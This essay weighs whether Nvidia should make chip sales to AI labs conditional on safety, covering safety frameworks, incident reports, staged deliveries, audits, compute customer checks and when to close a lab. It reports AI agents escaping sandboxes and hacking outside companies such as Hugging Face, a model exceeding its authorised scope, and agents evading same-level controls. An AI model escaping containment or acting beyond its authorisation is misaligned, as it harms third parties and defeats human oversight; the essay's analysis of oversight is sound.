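Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which sets out the precautions the lab will take once its models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. They also publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a particular model and what they found. Because a framework commits the lab in advance, a supplier can compare what the lab promised with what it did. But the lab wrote the framework and can rewrite it. A system card may also contain little about models that the lab uses internally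 and has not released.

A lab's record of incidents is harder for the lab to slant in its own favor, though it includes only the incidents that come to light. Roach reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system, and that Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. It would be rash to rank the two labs by those numbers, because a lab that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. A supplier that only counted disclosures would also favor labs that didn't disclose their incidents.

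A pause in training is ambiguous evidence about a lab. Labs usually pause because something has gone wrong, but a lab that gives up time and money to do so suggests that it takes the problem seriously. The supplier would want to know what changed between the pause and the restart.

Outside evaluators can test some of the lab's claims. Their reports are more useful if they chose the tests themselves, had access to the models before release and could publish without the lab's approval.

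State laws add a few requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into another company's computers may not qualify under that heading. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

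### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has had a safety framework since December 2023. The April 2025 version defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each, but it also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI usually publishes a system card with a major model, but it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

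The most serious item is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. A supplier would want to know why Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

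Axios reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and that it would rewrite its safety rules. On 26 August the research organisations METR and Redwood published their own reports on the attack alongside OpenAI's, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on the company's version.

In September, however, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running software that might misbehave, and that the company was pausing more work. Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release counts in OpenAI's favour as a product decision, but the test results are evidence against its ability to control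 what it builds.

These facts support the conclusion that OpenAI did not reliably contain its agents in the summer and autumn of 2026, and that it was willing to stop valuable work when it found this out. They don't establish how likely a disaster is, or show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, some of which had similar incidents. A supplier could reasonably attach conditions to its next delivery, but it would need more evidence to justify refusing the sale altogether.

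Nvidia may have better evidence than most about OpenAI. Roach notes that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so it presumably has access to that company's records of the attack by OpenAI's agents. But Nvidia is not impartial, because it owns the company that was attacked and is also OpenAI's supplier, shareholder and future guarantor.

### What a contract could require

A contract could require the lab to tell the supplier about serious incidents within a few days, give notice of unusually large training runs, and share the results of outside tests. But if every reported escape stopped the next delivery, the lab would have a strong reason not to look for escapes. It would be better to keep supplying a lab that reports promptly while it fixes the problem, and to suspend one that conceals an incident.

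The contract could also stagger deliveries and make each one depend on an audit. The Ohio campus will open in nine phases, so if Nvidia supplied the campus's 1.5 million GPUs evenly, it would deliver about 167,000 in each phase.

Staging can make a sale acceptable that would otherwise be too dangerous. Take the lab from the earlier example, which is equally likely to be careful, with a risk of 2 per cent a chip, or reckless, with a risk of 30 per cent. At the invented prices of $1,000 of benefit per chip and $20,000 of damage per harmful chip, selling it 100,000 chips at once has an expected value of minus $220 million. Now suppose the supplier delivers 10,000 chips, has an auditor establish which kind of lab it is, and sends the other 90,000 only if it is careful. The small delivery loses $22 million on average. The large one gains $54 million if the lab is careful, which happens half the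 time, so the whole arrangement is worth

−22 + 0.5 × 54 = 5

or $5 million. An audit before any delivery would raise this to $30 million.

The result depends heavily on how often the auditor misses a reckless lab. If the audit passes a reckless lab one time in five, the expected value falls to minus $40 million, because sending 90,000 chips to a reckless lab loses $450 million. The sale stops being worthwhile if the auditor misses more than about one reckless lab in 45. The calculation probably overstates the harm from the small delivery, though, since 10,000 chips may be too few for the experiment that worries people. If those chips did no harm, the sale would still be worthwhile with an auditor who missed about one reckless lab in six.

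An audit right therefore has to let auditors, at a minimum, test the lab's containment themselves and talk to staff without managers present. Nvidia would need to see only the auditors' conclusion, not the lab's designs. This would ease the lab's fear that its secrets might reach rivals.

A suspension clause sets out when the supplier may stop supply and what it may withhold. The State Department's guidance suggests reserving the right to end access, deny software updates and withdraw training if the seller finds misuse "in its sole discretion". It also suggests choosing cloud access, or licence keys that expire, over equipment that the seller cannot switch off. A chip supplier could at least withhold later deliveries, repairs and software support.

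Giving the seller sole discretion would suit a small sale of spyware better than a 20-year lease. OpenAI could hardly plan its business around Nvidia's opinion, and Nvidia could misuse the clause to demand a higher price. Independent experts could decide instead. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work. The declaration affected commercial rights, not safety, and the companies may have changed the terms since. Still, the agreement shows that a lab and a major supplier could agree to let outsiders settle a technical question with a lot of money at stake.

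In Nvidia's case, the clause would also have to specify who pays OpenAI's rent during a suspension. Otherwise, the guarantee would make Nvidia reluctant to use the clause.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any lab's chip or cloud contract already makes supply conditional on AI safety, because companies usually publish little beyond the financial terms. The terms Nvidia has described for Ohio include no such condition. Supply can depend on other aspects of a customer's conduct, as Microsoft showed when it enforced its ban on mass surveillance.

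### The tools Nvidia sells

Nvidia began offering labs safety equipment in late September 2026, when it introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, according to SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*. One part, OpenShell, is free software that limits what an agent can do and records its actions. Another, Sentry, runs on a separate Nvidia chip that the agent cannot reach. Nvidia says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area.

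The design addresses a weakness in existing controls. Nvidia says that in the recent incidents, agents got round controls that ran at the same level as the applications they were using. A guard on separate hardware should be harder to get round, although the claim about milliseconds is Nvidia's own. The announcement names Anthropic and SpaceXAI among the participating companies, but not OpenAI.

Customers may use whichever parts of the platform they like. Nvidia could instead supply a lab only if Sentry, or an equally good system from another company, monitored the lab's most capable agents during tests. This condition would be much easier to check than whether a lab is "responsible". It would also sell more Nvidia hardware, so an outside body should probably decide what counts as equally good. It wouldn't cover every danger, since a lab can keep its agents inside the sandbox and then release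 a harmful model on purpose.

### Customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies do much of this work under government supervision. They wanted the US government to require anyone who rents out enough computing to train a frontier model to run checks similar to those of banks, which have long had to verify their clients and report suspicious ones.

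Their scheme would start from a threshold for the total number of operations, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. They chose this measure because cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip and can easily convert those hours into operations. A company that rents out 100,000 chips for 90 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, has supplied about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the 10²⁶ that California's law uses to define a frontier model. The company cannot tell from the bill whether the customer used all of these operations for one training run or for answering questions.

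Above the threshold, cloud companies would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched profiles the government considered high-risk. The government could then order the companies to deny those customers access. Egan and Heim preferred this to controls on chip sales because a cloud company can withdraw access at any time. They also considered that a customer might be an AI system renting computers to copy itself, and wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity.

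Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had a blunter idea. He wanted the United States to restrict the most advanced chips to companies that agreed to minimum standards. This is a customer-level test in which the government sets the standards.

The government took up part of the approach. In October 2023, the month the paper appeared, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. In January 2024, the department published a draft that would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

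The export rule of November 2026 revived customer checks, but only to find large tenants from restricted countries. Egan and Heim had also hoped the checks would provide a basis for domestic safety rules.

### Leaving the judgement to governments

There is a good case for having a government decide which labs may buy chips. It can demand documents and punish lies, and its decision can bind every supplier, so a refused lab could not buy from AMD instead. Voters can remove the government, and a lab can challenge its decisions in court. It also has no shares in the lab's competitors. Private companies that try to coordinate face legal trouble. Several labs agreed to slow the pace of development and, according to Roach, faced an antitrust lawsuit as a result.

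Arms companies often rely on their governments' review of sales in this way. The Lieber Institute's *Arms Exporters' Corporate Liability for Due Diligence Failures* (2023), by Machiko Kanetake and Cedric Ryngaert, cites a human rights report in which Lockheed Martin did so for its foreign sales. Kanetake and Ryngaert argue that a licence does not replace the seller's own checks, because a company that has dealt with a client for years knows things that officials don't.

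Nvidia has a weaker case than Lockheed for leaving the judgement to the government. The US government reviews exports of fighter jets, but the export rules do not cover how safely an American lab develops AI at home, so Nvidia currently has no such review to defer to. It would be consistent for Nvidia to ask for one and promise to follow it. According to SMARTmania, Huang instead told a conference in San Francisco in September that the industry needs no new laws, and that companies should hold back products whose safety they doubt.

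### When to close a lab

In an interview on 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked Huang about the attack on Hugging Face. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang saw two engineering problems: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had told the software clearly enough which ways of reaching its goal were off limits. But Huang also addressed the worst case, saying that if labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

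Closure is a severe penalty, but it applies only to a lab that cannot control its experiments at all. *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview (冷眸, 2026), reports that Huang wanted a lab that has an accident to find the root cause and improve its procedures. He considers an accident ordinary engineering as long as the lab knows what went wrong and still has to fix it. As he put it to Klein, the lab itself would have to say that it could not control its experiments, and few companies would volunteer an admission that would close them.

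A more practical test would look at what happens after a lab claims to have fixed the problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab cannot contain its agents. If it cannot, the chance of another escape within a year of the supposed fix is 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it can. One such escape raises the probability that the lab cannot contain its agents to about 47 per cent, and a second, after another supposed fix, raises it to about 88 per cent. These figures are invented and are not an estimate for OpenAI, but they show why repeated failures after a repair should count for much more than a first accident. Somebody would still have to decide which escapes are serious enough to count and how high the probability must be before the lab closes.

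A lab's managers know the most about its experiments and have the most to lose by stopping them. Huang trusts them more than many of their employees do. Dina reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter saying that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Huang replied that nobody is forcing the labs to ship untested products, but he supported the letter's call for third-party safety auditors. He thinks most labs put 80 per cent of their effort into making models more capable, and said that labs will come to put most of it into checking them. He expects the computing used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold, which would be good for both safety and Nvidia's sales.

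An auditor could establish whether containment had failed again, but someone would need the power to act on the finding. Huang did not explain who "we" were. He told Klein that the country has plenty of laws and should apply them, and he mentioned civil and criminal liability, which mostly apply after someone is harmed. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before then, but a prosecutor or a likely victim would have to bring the case and prove the danger. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives nobody the power to close a lab.

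Nvidia could stop its deliveries without waiting for others to act. That would keep a lab from growing, at least while chips were scarce, but it would not shut the lab down, because the lab could keep running the same experiments on its existing machines.
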